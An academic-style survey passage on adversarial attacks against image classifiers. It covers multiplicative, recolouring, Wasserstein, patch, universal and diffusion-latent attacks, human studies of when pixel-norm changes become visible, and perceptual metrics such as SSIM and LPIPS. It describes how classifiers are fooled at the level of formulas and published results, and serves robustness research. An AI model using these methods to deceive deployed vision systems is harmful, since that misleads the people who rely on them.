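Photographs easily meet both conditions. Jordan and colleagues checked 384 random CIFAR-10 pictures, and every one contained at least one pixel of each kind. The theorem does not cover classifiers, but in practice the additional pictures did lower accuracy. Against the network trained on both attacks, adding a flow of up to 0.4 pixels to noise of up to 8 levels reduced accuracy from 36.1% to 22.8%. The combined attack was stronger even though its average LPIPS distance, a measure of distortion, was slightly lower.

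### A uniform change in brightness

Making a picture brighter by adding the same number b to every pixel looks like the simplest additive perturbation of all:

x' = x + b, where |b| ≤ ε.

The l-infinity size of the difference is |b|, so a limit on b is also a limit on the noise. If b is at most 8 grey levels, every picture the attacker can submit lies in the standard noise ball for CIFAR-10. The attack is still non-additive under the definition used here, because the attacker searches over one number instead of 3,072. But a model that resists every perturbation in that ball also resists this attack. The distinction matters once the limit on b exceeds the noise budget.

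Multiplying every pixel by the same factor c separates additive from non-additive perturbations more clearly. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) define a functional attack as one that applies the same function f to every pixel, turning (x₁, …, xₙ) into (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)). For f(x) = cx, they proved a counterpart to the theorem about noise and flow.

Suppose an attacker can change a picture's brightness factor by up to 10% and then add noise of up to 0.03 to each pixel. If two pixels have values 0.5 and 0.8, dimming by 10% gives 0.45 and 0.72, and adding 0.03 to the first gives 0.48 and 0.72. Noise alone cannot produce this result, because the second pixel has changed by 0.08. A brightness factor alone cannot either, because 0.48 is 96% of 0.5 while 0.72 is 90% of 0.8. The same argument works for any picture with a pixel brighter than 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. In a darker picture,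 a 10% change in brightness never exceeds the noise budget.

### Multiplicative noise

An attacker can also choose a separate factor for every value in the picture. Lo and Patel (2021), in *MultAV*, did this for videos:

x' = x ⊙ m, where x'/x and x/x' are both at most 1.04.

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each value in x by the corresponding factor in m. At each step, the attack multiplies or divides every value by 1.01, depending on the sign of the gradient, and then cuts back any change that exceeds the permitted ratio. A value of 200 can rise to 208 or fall to about 192, a value of 50 can change by about 2 levels, and a black pixel cannot change at all.

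Lo and Patel rewrite MultAV as x + x ⊙ (m − 1), which is additive noise whose permitted size depends on the picture. Since log x' = log x + log m, MultAV is also an ordinary l-infinity attack on the logarithms of the pixel values, with a budget of log 1.04. Whether it counts as additive therefore depends on whether we describe brightness by pixel values or their logarithms.

Experiments also suggest that the two kinds of noise are closely related. On UCF101, a collection of 13,320 short videos of human actions, MultAV reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 76.9% to 7.2%. After adversarial training on ordinary noise of up to 4 grey levels, accuracy under MultAV was 41.6%, compared with 47.0% after training on MultAV itself. Lo and Patel emphasize this 5.4-point gap, which grew to more than 11 points in networks with added denoising layers, but training on ordinary noise still gave most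 of the protection.

### One colour map for every pixel

Laidlaw and Feizi's main attack, ReColorAdv, applies the functional formula to colours. It replaces each pixel's colour c with f(c), so pixels of the same colour still match each other after the attack. The attack stores f as a grid of reference colours and handles colours between grid points by interpolating from the eight nearest ones.

In the RGB version, no grid colour may move by more than 0.1 in any channel, or about 25 grey levels. A term like stAdv's flow loss penalises moving neighbouring grid colours differently. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that people tolerate larger changes when the changes are uniform. They describe the resulting images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but did not test this on people.

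Non-additive attacks do not always have fewer parameters than additive ones. ReColorAdv uses a grid with 25 points along each of three axes and three numbers at each point, for a total of 46,875 numbers, about 15 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image contains. Most of the grid's numbers have no effect because no pixel has a colour near their grid points.

The map constrains the attacker more in some pictures than in others. In a photograph of a plain blue sky, almost all the pixels have to change together. In a small picture with many distinct colours, pixels that use different grid points can change separately, although the smoothness penalty still discourages large differences between them. The attack then begins to resemble noise with a budget of 25 levels.

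ReColorAdv reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0% when it used CIELUV, a colour system designed to match perceived differences. A network that was trained on greyscale pictures and converted its inputs to greyscale still fell to 4.1%, because the attack can change brightness as well as colour.

Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, describe a continuous path from recolouring to noise. They replace each pixel's colour p with Ap + b, where A is a 3 by 3 matrix and b is a list of three numbers. They can limit how far these 12 numbers are from the identity, the values that leave the picture unchanged.

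Dividing the picture into segments of similar colour, each with its own A and b, gives the attacker more freedom. With one segment, the same A and b apply to the whole picture. With as many segments as pixels, the attacker can set every A to the identity and choose b separately for each pixel, which is ordinary additive noise. There is no specific number of segments at which the transformation becomes noise.

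### Moving brightness between pixels

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, write the altered picture as x + Δ, as in an additive attack, but they do not limit the size of Δ. They treat brightness as a material that the attacker moves from pixel to pixel, and limit the cost of moving it. The cost is the amount moved times the distance in pixels. The Wasserstein distance between two pictures is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

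d(x, x') = min over Π of the sum over i and j of Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ.

Πᵢⱼ is the amount of brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The plan Π must use up all the brightness in x and produce exactly the brightness in x'. Both pictures are first rescaled to a total brightness of 1, so a radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two.

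A change can be within this limit and still be large in a pixel norm, or the reverse. If a black picture contains ten white pixels, moving one of them to the neighbouring position gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, although it changes two pixel values by the full range from black to white. In a picture 32 pixels wide whose left half is white and whose right half is black, darkening the left half by 8 grey levels and brightening the right half by 8 stays within the usual l-infinity limit. But this moves about 3% of the brightness by an average of 16 pixels, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.5, five times the Wasserstein limit.

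Wasserstein attacks combine the search method of an additive attack with a limit based on moving brightness between pixels. They run projected gradient descent on the pixel values. Exact projection is slow, so Wong and colleagues approximate it and move brightness only within a 5 by 5 block around each pixel. Within a Wasserstein radius of 0.1, their attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%.

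A Wasserstein radius of 0.1 covers very few shifts and rotations, although Wong and colleagues present Wasserstein distance as a natural way to cover them. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel moves all its brightness by one pixel, so the distance is about 1, ten times that radius. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) reports an average distance of 0.8 for CIFAR-10 pictures rotated by 5 degrees.

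They also found that the definition puts a picture and a dimmed copy of it at distance zero, because it rescales both to the same total brightness. Dividing every pixel value by 30 caused a network that Wong and colleagues had trained against Wasserstein attacks to misclassify 86% of the MNIST test digits. Hu and colleagues fixed this flaw by requiring both pictures to have the same total brightness before rescaling.

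Clipping pixel values to the valid range can also push the picture back outside the Wasserstein ball. Hu and colleagues found that, with stronger attacks, the clipped pictures exceeded the budget by 50% on average. They built the pixel limits into the projection instead and took larger steps along the l2 gradient. At one budget, their attack reduced the trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20%, compared with 82% under the original attack.

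### Visible patches

A patch attack replaces part of the picture with a pattern designed to fool the classifier:

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p.

The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and p is the pattern. The attacker may choose any pixel values for p, so the only limit is the area of the patch. In Lo and Patel's experiments, the patch was 30 by 30 pixels on the video frames. The multiplicative version of this attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 76.9% to 2.3%.

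A patch with a fixed position is an additive attack, even though it is obvious to anyone who looks. Choosing its pattern freely gives exactly the same pictures as adding unlimited noise inside the rectangle. The limit on the attack resembles an l0 budget, but the altered pixels must all lie together.

The attack becomes a hybrid if the attacker also searches for the best position, angle or size of the patch. Physical attacks involve such transformations whether the attacker wants them or not. For example, someone who prints an adversarial pattern on a pair of glasses to fool a face-recognition system chooses its colours, but the camera then captures the pattern from different angles and distances.

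### One perturbation for many pictures

A universal attack uses the same perturbation on every picture. Zhang and colleagues' attack, GUAP, combines a universal flow field f with a universal noise pattern δ:

x' = F_f(x) + δ,

where F_f bends the picture according to the flow field.

The objection that every change is additive fails when the same change is applied to more than one picture. A flow that shifts everything sideways by one pixel reverses every value in a picture of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, but leaves a picture of a blank wall unchanged. No single noise pattern has both effects, so a universal flow is not equivalent to universal noise.

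GUAP trains a neural network that takes random numbers and outputs a flow field and a noise pattern. After each output, the attack scales both to their limits, applies them to a batch of training pictures and adjusts the network to change more of the pictures' labels. After training, the attacker can apply the resulting flow field and noise pattern to a new picture without further search.

Zhang and colleagues limited the noise to 0.03 or 0.04, about 8 or 10 grey levels. Their flow limit of 0.1 applies to an average difference between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, so, like stAdv's flow loss, it does not restrict a displacement that all pixels share, though they interpret it as a limit on how far pixels can move.

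On 50,000 ImageNet pictures, noise of up to 0.04 changed the label that GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, gave to 90.6% of them. Adding the flow raised this to 94.4% with the noise reduced to 0.03, and to 97.8% with noise of 0.04. The differences were smaller on CIFAR-10, where success rates ranged from 84% to 90%. If an attack made a network give every CIFAR-10 picture the same label, about 90% of the labels would change, so the strongest attacks there may have reached a limit.

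### Noise inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Many of these models work on a compressed version of the picture called a latent code. An encoder turns pixels into the code, and a decoder turns the code back into pixels. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model, compresses a 512 by 512 pixel colour picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

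To attack a picture, the attacker encodes it and runs the denoising process in reverse, which gives a noisy code z from which the model can regenerate approximately the same picture. The attacker then adds a perturbation δ to that code and lets the model turn the result into a new picture:

x' = G(z + δ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

G stands for the denoising steps followed by the decoder. The classifier's loss on x' has a gradient with respect to δ, so the attacker can adjust δ with the same projected gradient descent used for pixel noise. Computing the gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so attackers often use only a few steps or an approximation.

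This attack is additive in the latent code, where an ordinary norm ball bounds δ. In pixels it is a transformation, because changing one number in the code can alter the texture or colour of a whole region. A limit on δ therefore does not set a fixed limit on pixel changes. Even with δ = 0, the result usually differs slightly from the original, because compression discards detail and the reversed denoising is only approximate. So the pictures the attacker can produce may not include the original, whereas every norm ball around x contains x.

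### Comparing the cases

The last column gives the largest change to a single pixel value, in grey levels, for the example limits shown.

| Attack | The attacker searches over | The limit applies to | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | One number per pixel value | Size of the noise: 8/255 | 8 |
| Uniform brightness | One factor | The factor: 0.9 to 1.1 | About 25, on the brightest pixels |
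| MultAV | One factor per pixel value | Ratio of new to old value: 1.04 | About 10 on the brightest pixels, 0 on black ones |
| ReColorAdv (red, green, blue) | A map from old colours to new ones | Shift of each colour: 0.1 per channel | About 25 |
| Wasserstein | One number per pixel value | Cost of moving brightness: 0.1 | Up to 255, depending on the picture |
| Patch | Pixel values inside the patch | Area: 30 by 30 pixels | 255 inside, 0 outside |
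| GUAP | One flow field and one noise pattern | Differences between neighbouring displacements: 0.1; size of the noise: 0.03 | About 8 from the noise, plus the effect of the flow |
| Diffusion-based | One number per entry in the latent code | Size of the noise in the code | No fixed limit |

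## Whether a small norm means an imperceptible change

Most papers on attacks and defences use a small pixel norm as a proxy for imperceptibility. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. By their count, a fifth of these assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

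The assumption combines three claims about the norm ball around a picture:

- Invisibility: every picture inside the ball looks the same as the original.
- Coverage: every picture that looks the same as the original lies inside the ball.
- Label preservation: every picture inside the ball keeps the original's true label.

Researchers rely on these claims for different purposes. Calling an attack imperceptible because its noise stays within the budget requires invisibility. Saying that a model resists all imperceptible changes because it resists noise in the ball requires coverage. Counting every changed answer inside the ball as a mistake requires only label preservation, which is a weaker claim than invisibility.

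### Invisible changes outside the ball

A small norm bound does not cover every imperceptible change. If a checkerboard of single black and white pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts sideways by one pixel, all 3,072 values change by the full range, as with one-pixel stripes. The l-infinity distance is 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255, and the l2 distance is √3072 ≈ 55.4, about 111 times the usual budget of 0.5. A person would still see the same fine checkerboard.

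No two 32-by-32 pictures can be farther apart than the original and its shifted copy, so an l2 ball around the original that includes the copy also includes every other picture of that size.

Less contrived pictures have the same problem. A picture with a black left half and a white right half has only one edge, so shifting it by one pixel changes a single column, or 96 values, by the full range. The l2 distance is about 9.8, still 20 times the budget.

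In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured the changes to two photographs, a dog and a horse, that Engstrom and colleagues had rotated and shifted to fool a CIFAR-10 network. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the largest change was at least 0.87, and the l2 distance from the original was at least 15.83. Sharif and colleagues describe the altered pictures as similar to the originals. But Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees, which viewers would notice, so one-pixel shifts are better evidence that an imperceptible change can have a large norm.

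Some additive changes that are hard to see also fall outside the ball. Adding one grey level to every value in a CIFAR-10 picture is practically invisible, but it changes every pixel, so the l0 distance is the maximum possible. The l1 distance is 3,072/255 ≈ 12, three times the l1 budget of 4 that some researchers use. The same change is well within the usual l2 and l-infinity balls.

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, used a person's judgment instead of a norm to decide which altered pictures were closest to the original. Their program generates a small set of altered pictures, the person picks the closest ones, and the program uses those choices to generate the next set. Around ten questions to the person were enough to find a picture that the network misclassified. Different people made similar choices, and these could differ from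 the pictures that were closest under the l1 norm.

### When people first notice a change

Sen and colleagues tested a lenient version of the norm assumption. It requires only that some value of p works for everyone's idea of a small change, and it allows each picture x its own threshold r(x), which psychologists call the just noticeable difference. If the assumption holds, an average observer should notice the difference between x and x' exactly when ‖x' − x‖p reaches r(x).

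If the assumption is right, all just noticeable changes to a picture must have the same norm, whatever form they take. Sen and colleagues tested this on photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. They altered each photograph in ten ways. Two used noise from the fast gradient sign method and PGD. The other eight changed every value in a chosen set by the same amount, raising dark values and lowering bright ones. The sets ranged from one value to all 268,203, and the altered pixels formed a rectangle, were scattered at random or covered the animal's eyes.

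Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change step by step and stopped when they first noticed a difference. They could step back to the original at any time. Of the 68 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, 42 passed all four attention checks, in which the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20.

The norm of a just noticeable change varied widely between types of change. On the panda image, the median l1 norm was 1,068,581 grey levels for fast gradient sign noise, about 120 times the 8,928 for changes to 96 scattered pixels. On the macaw image, the median l2 norm was about 1,049 for PGD noise and about 4,402 for a change to every value.

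The choice of norm affects how changes to two rectangles on the cat compare in size. People noticed a change to a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels at a median of 35 grey levels, and a change to a square of 101 by 101 pixels at a median of 12. A norm that matched perception would give these two changes the same size.

| Norm, in grey levels | Small rectangle, changed by 35 | Large square, changed by 12 | Larger size divided by smaller |
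|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 10,080 | 367,236 | 36 |
| l2 | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
| l3 | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |
| l-infinity | 35 | 12 | 2.9 |

The l1 and l2 norms overstate how noticeable the large square is, because they give too much weight to the number of altered pixels. The l-infinity norm does not depend on that number. An intermediate norm does better, and for this pair the two sizes would be equal at p ≈ 4.4. Across all their data, Sen and colleagues found that p = 3 gave the most consistent sizes, though these still varied considerably.

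Other comparisons rule out every value of p. When an attacker changes s values by the same amount a, the norm is a · s^(1/p), so two changes with the same s have equal norms only if a is also the same, whatever p is. On the cat, people noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at a median of 62 grey levels, but to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37. A norm can't account for this difference because it doesn't depend on where the altered pixels are.

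Visibility also depended on which colour values changed. In the panda image, people noticed changes to the red values of 288 pixels at 57.5 grey levels. They noticed changes to all three colour values of 96 pixels, which is also 288 values, at 31 grey levels.

In one case, altering more of the picture made the change harder to see. People noticed a change to the central square of the panda picture at a median of 6 grey levels, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. If any norm with a finite p above zero predicted visibility, people would have noticed the change to the whole picture first. Sen and colleagues suggest that people saw the edge of the square against the black and white fur.

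The medians also show that a budget of 8 grey levels does not keep changes invisible, at least on photographs of this size. Half the participants noticed the altered square on the panda at 6 levels or fewer. Fast gradient sign noise changes nearly every value by the same amount, so its median l1 size of 1,068,581 corresponds to about 4 grey levels per value. Noise that used the full budget of 8 would therefore be about twice as strong as the level at which half the participants noticed it.

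The test was strict because participants could step back and forth between the altered picture and the original. Someone who sees only the altered picture would probably notice less. The experiment used only three photographs, so its thresholds are rough guides, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all pictures.

### Digits that people read differently

Sharif and colleagues tested for a more serious failure, in which people see a different object. They ran three online studies, one each for l0, l2 and l-infinity, with 399 participants in total. Each participant labelled 25 small pictures from MNIST or CIFAR-10, choosing from ten labels, and saw pictures of only one kind:

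- unaltered pictures;
- pictures altered to fool a network;
- pictures altered by a similarly small amount to fool both the network and people.

Sharif and colleagues showed original pictures and their altered versions to separate groups, so no participant compared the two directly. They reasoned that if the groups label a picture and its altered version differently, the two can't look alike. The test misses visible changes that don't affect the label, but when the labels differ, the change is neither invisible nor label-preserving.

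In the l0 study, when about 4% of a digit's pixels were changed (roughly 31 of 784), people were likely to label it correctly only 3% of the time. Earlier attacks had changed a comparable number of pixels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that Sharif and colleagues could also reliably fool people on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity noise of 25/255, about three times the usual budget.

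Sharif and colleagues warn against concluding that published adversarial examples are visible. They searched the norm ball for pictures that would mislead people, whereas an ordinary attack searches for pictures that mislead a network. A ball can contain pictures that look completely different from the original even if a particular attack never finds them.

### Models that ignore a real change

Tramèr and colleagues found that such pictures can make a model's robust accuracy misleading. They looked for a picture x' within distance ε of x that has a different true label from x but the same predicted label, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. They call this an invariance adversarial example because the model fails to respond to a change that matters.

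Their automatic attack on MNIST does not use the model. Given an 8, for example, it finds the most similar digit with a different label, perhaps a 3, and rotates and shifts the 3 slightly to line it up with the 8. The l0 version then groups the pixels that differ and copies some of these groups from the 3 into the 8, trying to change the digit with as few pixels as possible. For comparison, one of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

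Forty people then labelled the results, which were mixed with unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Budget on MNIST | Automatic attack | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| l0, about 26 pixels on average when successful | 55% | not reported |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A perturbation within the standard MNIST budget of 0.3 can therefore change the true label of at least a fifth of the digits. Goodfellow's argument for budgets of that size relied on distances between digits in the dataset, which contains only a small sample of the digits people can read. Turning an 8 into a readable 3 can take a much smaller change than making it match any 3 in MNIST.

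In 2019, Zhang and others published a network with a certificate, or proof, that its accuracy on the MNIST test set would be at least 87% under l-infinity noise of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched what people now saw only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, its label matched what people saw 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among the ten labels.

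The proof correctly shows that the network's prediction stays the same throughout the ball, but for many of these digits the ball includes altered images for which that prediction is wrong.

Robust training made this kind of error more common. On the automatically altered digits whose label had changed at a budget of 0.4, an ordinary network's labels matched people's 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five defended networks. Some of those defenses were designed for a different norm or a smaller budget, so the figures do not measure how well they work for their intended purpose. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against l-infinity noise with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and the networks' labels for the altered digits matched people's less often as the training budget increased.

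A network can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still score well, because MNIST contains so few borderline digits. Tramèr and colleagues cite the number of bright pixels as a clue that is too robust. A high count should be weak evidence that a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts an 8 fairly well, and noise of 0.4 barely affects the count. A network that relies on such clues does well on the test set and under attack, yet misses the few strokes that turn an 8 into a 3.

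Training with small rotations and shifts of the digits, as well as noise, reduced the problem by making some of these clues less reliable. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large noise budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

### Why no single budget fixes the problem

A smaller budget would avoid the label changes, but it would also exclude more harmless changes. For a picture x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label. Pixel norms don't rank pictures as people do, so a picture with the same label as x can lie farther from x than ε*(x), and any budget below ε*(x) excludes it. In Goodfellow's l2 measurements, for example, a 4 lay closer to a certain 9 than to a noisy but readable copy of itself.

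A defender must therefore accept one of two kinds of error. If the perturbation budget used in training is below ε*(x), the model may still misclassify x after a harmless change that falls outside the ball, while a larger budget trains the model to ignore some changes that alter the label.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect distance for comparing pictures is as hard as recognizing the pictures. Suppose a distance always placed pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. A program could then label any new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example, provided it had an example of every label. Imperfect distances can still be useful.

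The MNIST budgets are unusually large because MNIST is the only image dataset on which researchers have trained models to resist large perturbations. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite Co and others, who used l-infinity noise of 16/255 to make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. Both "cat" and "shower curtain" are valid answers in ImageNet, so it is unclear whether a model that answers "shower curtain" has made a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues also note that some CIFAR-10 defences aim to resist noise of 32/255, which is enough to turn one category gradually into another.

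### How many CIFAR-10 errors are really errors?

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, most altered pictures keep their label, but apparently not all. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) studied why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen so slowly. Ordinary accuracy was close to 100%, but the best robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was 71.07%. Mądry and colleagues had reported about 46% in 2017.

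They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, and fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic pictures. They used these formulas to choose a more efficient setup, and trained a network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and 93.68% on unaltered pictures. This was a record in 2024.

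The same formulas predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training data. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or an estimated 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

To find out where the remaining 10% came from, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, labelled all of them. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 were invalid. In some of these, no clear object was visible. In 39% of them, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the picture look like something else.

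| Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy by assuming that people would correctly classify all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, although nobody labelled those pictures. The overall estimate of 90.46% therefore implies an average accuracy of about 64% on the 2,629 pictures that people did label.

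Each of the three people did at least 21% better on the unaltered versions of the same pictures, so low resolution alone does not explain these mistakes. The raters were few and all belonged to the research team, so the 7% of test pictures judged invalid is a rough figure. The predicted ceiling of 90% is extrapolated far beyond any network the team trained, so its close match with the human estimate may be partly luck.

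The result also seems to depend on which network the attacker targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence from Gaziv and others that pictures designed against robust networks fool people more easily than those designed against ordinary ones. An ordinary network often fails because of faint patterns that mean nothing to a person. A robust network is unaffected by many of those patterns, so an attacker has to change something closer to what people use to recognize the object. As defences improve, attacks may therefore produce more pictures whose true label is in doubt, even under the same norm bound.

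### What a norm ball is still good for

Adversarial noise is invisible if its norm bound is so small that rounding to whole grey levels erases it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this limit on precision to justify measuring noise with the l-infinity norm. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice" and adds that people also judge a change by how many pixels it affects, which l-infinity does not measure.

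A change of one grey level is not lost in rounding, and is well below the medians of 4 to 9.5 levels at which participants noticed widespread changes to the panda. It is also enough to make some ordinary networks misclassify a picture, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed with a photograph of a panda. So the original discovery that networks can fail on pictures that look unchanged does not depend on the larger budgets researchers now use to test defences.

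Those larger budgets need a different justification, such as Goodfellow's view that norm balls exist to supply test images with known labels. He called them the "drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient, and thought the subject should not be "primarily about human perception". This use requires label preservation but not invisibility or coverage.

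Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that researchers should drop the bound and count as adversarial any altered picture that keeps its true label but fools the model. This would include rotations, blur and plainly visible noise. This definition describes what people want from a robust model better than a norm ball does, but people would again have to label every altered picture. A norm ball avoids that work and lets two research groups compare their models under the same limit.

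The argument holds only in a weaker form than the claim that small norms mean imperceptible changes. If a ball is small enough that every picture in it keeps the original's label, a model that changes its answer inside the ball has made a mistake. Resisting every change in such a ball is therefore a minimum requirement for a robust model, but it doesn't show that the model will also resist a one-pixel shift that lands outside the ball.

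The perturbation budgets in common use differ in how well they preserve an image's correct label. On MNIST, a budget of 0.3 is too large for at least a fifth of the digits, and a model with perfect robust accuracy at 0.4 must misclassify many digits that people can read. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 preserves most labels, so a rise in robust accuracy from 71% to 74% probably still reflects real progress, but 100% is not a sensible goal.

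Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid pictures, which would make the scores easier to interpret. But an attack alters pictures differently for each network, so a picture that becomes unrecognizable when one network is attacked may remain clear when another is. Researchers would therefore need to recheck a fixed list of exclusions whenever a much stronger defence appeared.

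## Measuring imperceptibility when no pixel norm applies

A small shift or a change of colour can move a picture far outside every usual norm ball while hardly altering how it looks. Instead of using a pixel norm, researchers who study such changes can limit the transformation's parameters, such as the angle of a rotation, or limit a perceptual distance, which is a computed score meant to follow human judgements of similarity. Only tests on people can show whether either substitute works, and the results depend partly on what the participants see and what they have to decide.

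### Parameter limits and their units

A parameter limit is easy to state and enforce. For example, an attacker can be restricted to rotating a picture by at most 7.5 degrees. But degrees of rotation, pixels of flow and shifts in colour have no common scale, so we can't tell from the limits alone which of two attacks makes the more visible change. Even for a single attack, changes at the same limit are easier to see in some pictures than in others.

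Two attacks can have similar numerical bounds even when one is much easier to see. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) collected human judgements of whether altered photographs differed from the originals. People said they did in 17% of pairs when the flow attack stAdv was limited to 0.05 in its own units, and in 42% when the recolouring attack ReColorAdv was limited to 0.06.

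### How SSIM works

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two pictures by their average brightness, their contrast and their pattern of light and dark. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, give a formula that we can write as

SSIM(x, x') = (2mm' + c₁)(2k + c₂) / [(m² + m'² + c₁)(v + v' + c₂)].

Here m and m' are the mean pixel values of the two pictures, and v and v' are their variances, which measure how widely the values spread around the mean. The covariance k is positive if the two pictures are bright in the same places and negative if one is bright where the other is dark. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by a number close to zero. Identical pictures score 1. Software usually applies the formula to many small windows and averages the results.

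If the constants in SSIM are ignored, adding 0.2 to every pixel in a row with the values 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 gives an SSIM of 0.70/0.74, or about 0.95, because the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the pattern is unchanged. Swapping light and dark to get 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 also changes every pixel by 0.2, so the two changes have the same size in every pixel norm. But the covariance with the original row is now negative, and the SSIM is −1, the lowest possible score.

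SSIM can separate a uniform brightening from a scrambled pattern even when both changes have the same size under every pixel norm. It still has trouble with movement because it compares pixels at the same position in both pictures. People would barely notice a one-pixel sideways shift, but on stripes one pixel wide it has exactly the same effect as swapping light and dark.

Nafi and colleagues use SSIM to guide an attack. They run ten existing noise attacks, take a weighted average of the resulting pictures, and repeat this over several stages. A computer adjusts the weights to minimize

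1.3 × (confidence in the true label) + 1.0 × (1 − SSIM).

Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, the combined attack succeeded on 99.8% of images with an average SSIM of 0.94. AdvAD, an attack based on a diffusion model, succeeded on 79.1% with an average SSIM of 0.83. The combined attack was tuned to raise SSIM, so the SSIM comparison is weak evidence about what people would see.

### How LPIPS works

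Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, compares the numbers that an image network computes from the two pictures. Richard Zhang and others introduced it in 2018. Laidlaw and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run both pictures through the same convolutional network and record the output of every layer. Each layer produces a grid, with a list of numbers called activations at every position.
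2. Rescale the list at each position to an l2 length of 1.
3. Divide all the numbers in a layer by √(wh), where w and h are the width and height of its grid, so that layers with large grids don't dominate.
4. Join the numbers from all the layers into one long list, φ(x). The distance is d(x, x') = ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖₂.

Suppose a layer has two activations at each position, and those at one position are (3, 4) for the original picture. Rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8). If the altered picture gives (6, 8), rescaling produces the same result, so the distance is zero. If it gives (4, 3), rescaling produces (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.28 away. In a grid of 10 by 10 positions, this change adds 0.028 to the distance if it happens at only one position and 0.28 if at all of them.

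LPIPS is an l2 distance between network activations instead of pixel values. The original version gives each activation a weight learned from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out because Zhang and others found that the distance works well without them.

An LPIPS distance depends on the network used to compute it. AlexNet gives distances about twice as large as ResNet-50 does, so an LPIPS limit is meaningless unless the researcher names the network.

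An LPIPS limit is also harder to enforce than a norm limit, but it can be enforced. Laidlaw and colleagues bring a picture back within the limit using a method that usually takes two or three iterations. They also tried a simpler method, which moves the picture in a straight line towards the original until the distance is small enough. Neither method guarantees the nearest permitted picture, but both produce one within the limit. Nafi and colleagues' claim that an attacker cannot strictly clip a picture to a given SSIM or LPIPS value is therefore too strong for LPIPS.

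### Testing LPIPS on people

Laidlaw and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them pairs of photographs from a 100-category subset of ImageNet. The photographs appeared one after the other for a second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second. Participants said whether the two were the same or different. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. As a control, they included pairs of identical photographs, and participants called 4.1% of these different.

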